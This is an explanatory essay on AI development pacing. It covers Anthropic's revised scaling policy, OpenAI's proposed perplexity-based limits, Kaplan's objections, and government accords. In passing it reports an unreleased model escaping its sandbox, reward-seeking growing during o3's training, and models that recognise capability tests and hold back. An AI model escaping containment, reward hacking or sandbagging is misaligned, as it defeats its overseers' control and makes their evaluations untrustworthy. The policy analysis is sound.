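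Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It said careful developers would then lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

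The new policy relies on published risk reports, a safety roadmap, outside review and recommendations for the whole industry. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8. Those revisions may have been minor, but they show that a company bound by a voluntary policy can change it.

Holden Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012, argued for the change. According to the commentator Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

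OpenAI had already written in April 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). If every company has such a clause, a single release without those safeguards could lead all the others to loosen their requirements.

Critics called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on November 18, 2026. They accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures by November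 24. Some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the count doesn't measure support for a pause.

The criticism is strong because a promise to stop matters only when stopping would hurt the company. A company that drops its promise as that point approaches gives outsiders little reason to trust its next one. Every competitor can also make Anthropic's argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Still, these points don't show that a pause by Anthropic alone would have reduced the danger, which depends on how quickly others would have caught up.

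### How long a lone pause could last

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best publicly available closed models. He put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind.

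Suppose the leading company stopped for six months and everyone else continued at the same pace. After three months, anyone could download a model as good as the leader's, and by the end of the pause the downloadable model would be three months ahead. Rivals with closed models would pass the leader sooner.

The faster AI progresses, the further a company falls behind its rivals during a pause of a given length. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If rivals have sped up as much, a company that pauses for six months to build a safeguard falls as far behind as it would have in a year at the old pace.

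These figures could understate how long a pause would last. The leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so their real lead may be longer than three months. Followers also learn from the leaders' products and might slow down if the leaders stopped.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company later said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost".

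That September, chief executive Sam Altman talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. OpenAI was also short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing some training may have freed capacity the company needed for customers. The pauses may have delayed OpenAI's progress but didn't stop it, since by late November it had an internal model that predicted text better than its latest public one.

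### A joint limit, measured by perplexity

Both companies would have less reason to move ahead if their rivals accepted the same limit. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI. One possible milestone was a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

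Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expanded on the idea on November 30. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Passing each limit would require showing that enough safeguards were in place. Constantin notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

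The suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers give the model a text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product is 1/64 and its cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

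Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for this yardstick on the grounds that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a huge amount of text, while most other techniques only harness that intelligence. A general measure could therefore give warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

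OpenAI also published the scores of 13 models on its own code, which it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so the typical probability given to the right token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, and that OpenAI acknowledges the test set is small.

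### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

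Perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, so it misses what a model learns there about solving problems, writing code and acting as an assistant. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models using a capability score that combines many tests. The figures below come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, and Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

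| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Starting point | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of its progress until late 2025.

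A developer could game a limit on pre-training perplexity by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could surely still be extremely capable.

Suppose one token in 200 of the test text contains a z, and the model gives each of these a one-in-a-million chance instead of one in two. Its log-perplexity rises by about 0.066. At OpenAI's recent pace, this would make the model look five months less advanced, though it would have lost little except the ability to write words containing z. An inspector could catch this by checking which tokens the model gets wrong, but subtler changes would be harder to find.

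A cap on perplexity would limit how much companies can improve pretraining, so they would work harder on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people want. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Reward-seeking also grew during the training of o3. The cap could therefore increase a more dangerous kind of optimization pressure than the one it reduces.

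Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* allows a rough estimate of how much progress would remain under a cap. Ivanov found that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year's usual progress would take about 23 months, with a margin of error from 16 to 34 months. Ivanov isn't sure that the result carries over to the leading closed models, especially if a cap made companies put all their resources into the second stage.

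### OpenAI's answer, and a problem of fairness

OpenAI had already conceded some of this. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki's original post named four difficulties with perplexity scores: they are hard to compare across companies, they don't translate into specific abilities, they ignore advances outside pretraining, and their lower limit is unknown because some of any text is unpredictable. Pachocki had also proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", which could accommodate Kaplan's first objection.

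Companies are hard to compare on perplexity because their models can split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the next word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token, so its perplexity is 16. The other splits it into two tokens with a probability of 1/4 each, so its perplexity is 4, although both models predict the word equally well.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, so a limit based on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Members of OpenAI's staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that adjusting for this difference was easy. They are right that it's easy, since developers can measure loss per character instead. Anthropic had a commercial reason to dislike the unadjusted limit, but Kaplan's objections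 would apply to the adjusted one too.

Critics also disagree about how easily companies could game perplexity. In a comment on the same post, Zach Stein-Perlman called it very easy to game. Davidmanheim thinks it is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient. Larsen and colleagues think it is harder to game than a rule that lets each company argue in writing that its model is safe. They conclude that a perplexity limit would be good, but less so than other ways to slow development.

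### Other yardsticks

Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is the most familiar alternative. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law, sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. But Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on compute allows increasingly capable models. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity for this reason.

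Compute is still harder to disguise than a test score because it requires chips and electricity. Stein-Perlman would cap the total compute a company uses for AI research. If the limit covered only finished models, researchers could keep discovering better algorithms, and progress might jump when the limit ended or someone stole the discoveries. Capping research compute would slow those discoveries. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports this approach.

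Kaplan would measure three things in addition to loss: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The first measure would have caught o3. But a company could game capability tests by not trying hard to get good results, and a model that recognizes the tests could hold back on its own.

The choice of measure also affects when a limit would have started to matter. An index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines the results of many capability tests, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, as reasoning models and reinforcement learning became more important. OpenAI's perplexity scores didn't start improving faster until early 2026. A regulator who watched only perplexity would have missed the first acceleration for almost two years.

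Whichever measure the companies adopt, outsiders need a way to check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. This would be an improvement, though the public may still see only part of what the evaluators find. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative in its November assessment, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

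### What would bind rivals

The US government has so far relied on voluntary promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight at the White House on September 29, 2026. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Altman has suggested discussing perplexity as part of the standards the companies agreed to develop.

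The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Its signers include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would go much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. Reason magazine objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover existing systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

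The US and China agreed in September on a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After a second meeting in November, President Trump said that both sides wanted "joint guardrails", while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. None of the written statements released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America (2026).

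| Measure | Who is bound | To what | How it is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six AI companies, voluntarily | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Auditors and the companies' own boards |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, voluntarily | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines or common risk limits to check against |
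| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | Developers under US law | No superintelligence or "precursor" systems, and a pause in advanced development | Presumably by the new Department of Artificial Intelligence it would create |
| US–China talks | The two governments | A dialogue, an incident channel and general statements about human control | No published limit to check against |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Developers that agree to them | No model beyond the limit until safeguards are shown | Not yet specified |

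Only the bill would force a company to stop, and it wouldn't apply to the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If a perplexity cap slowed the leading American companies to 52% of their usual pace, as in Ivanov's estimate, a follower three months behind would catch up in about six months by continuing at full speed. If the American companies stopped completely, the follower would catch up in three months.

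### Arguments over joint limits

The best argument for a joint limit is that it removes the reason companies give for not stopping alone. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that a cautious developer loses ground to careless ones. If they mean it, each would lose much less ground under a limit that applied to all developers than by pausing alone. The leading developers are also few enough to make an agreement possible.

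Supporters can add that waiting for clear evidence of danger may be a mistake. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to work less well as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested or trained. If so, the evidence will be least reliable when developers most need it, and they would do better to agree on a limit while their monitors still work.

Opponents of a limit can point to the benefits it would delay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman themselves credit AI with speeding up science and helping find treatments for diseases. They also write that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. An agreement among the leading companies on how good their products may become would weaken that competition, even if safety were the only motive.

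A harder objection, from Stein-Perlman, is that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to end the pause, and nobody is likely to find out soon. The companies would then have to hold the limit indefinitely or lift it without good evidence. Davidmanheim draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty, arguing that developers should stop all training until they agree on rules.

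The disagreement depends partly on how long it will take to build better monitors and how long a limit can hold, and nobody has measured either well. If the monitors take a year and a rival not bound by the limit catches up in six months, the limit will fail before the monitors are ready. Bringing that rival into the agreement would do more to prevent this than better measurement would.
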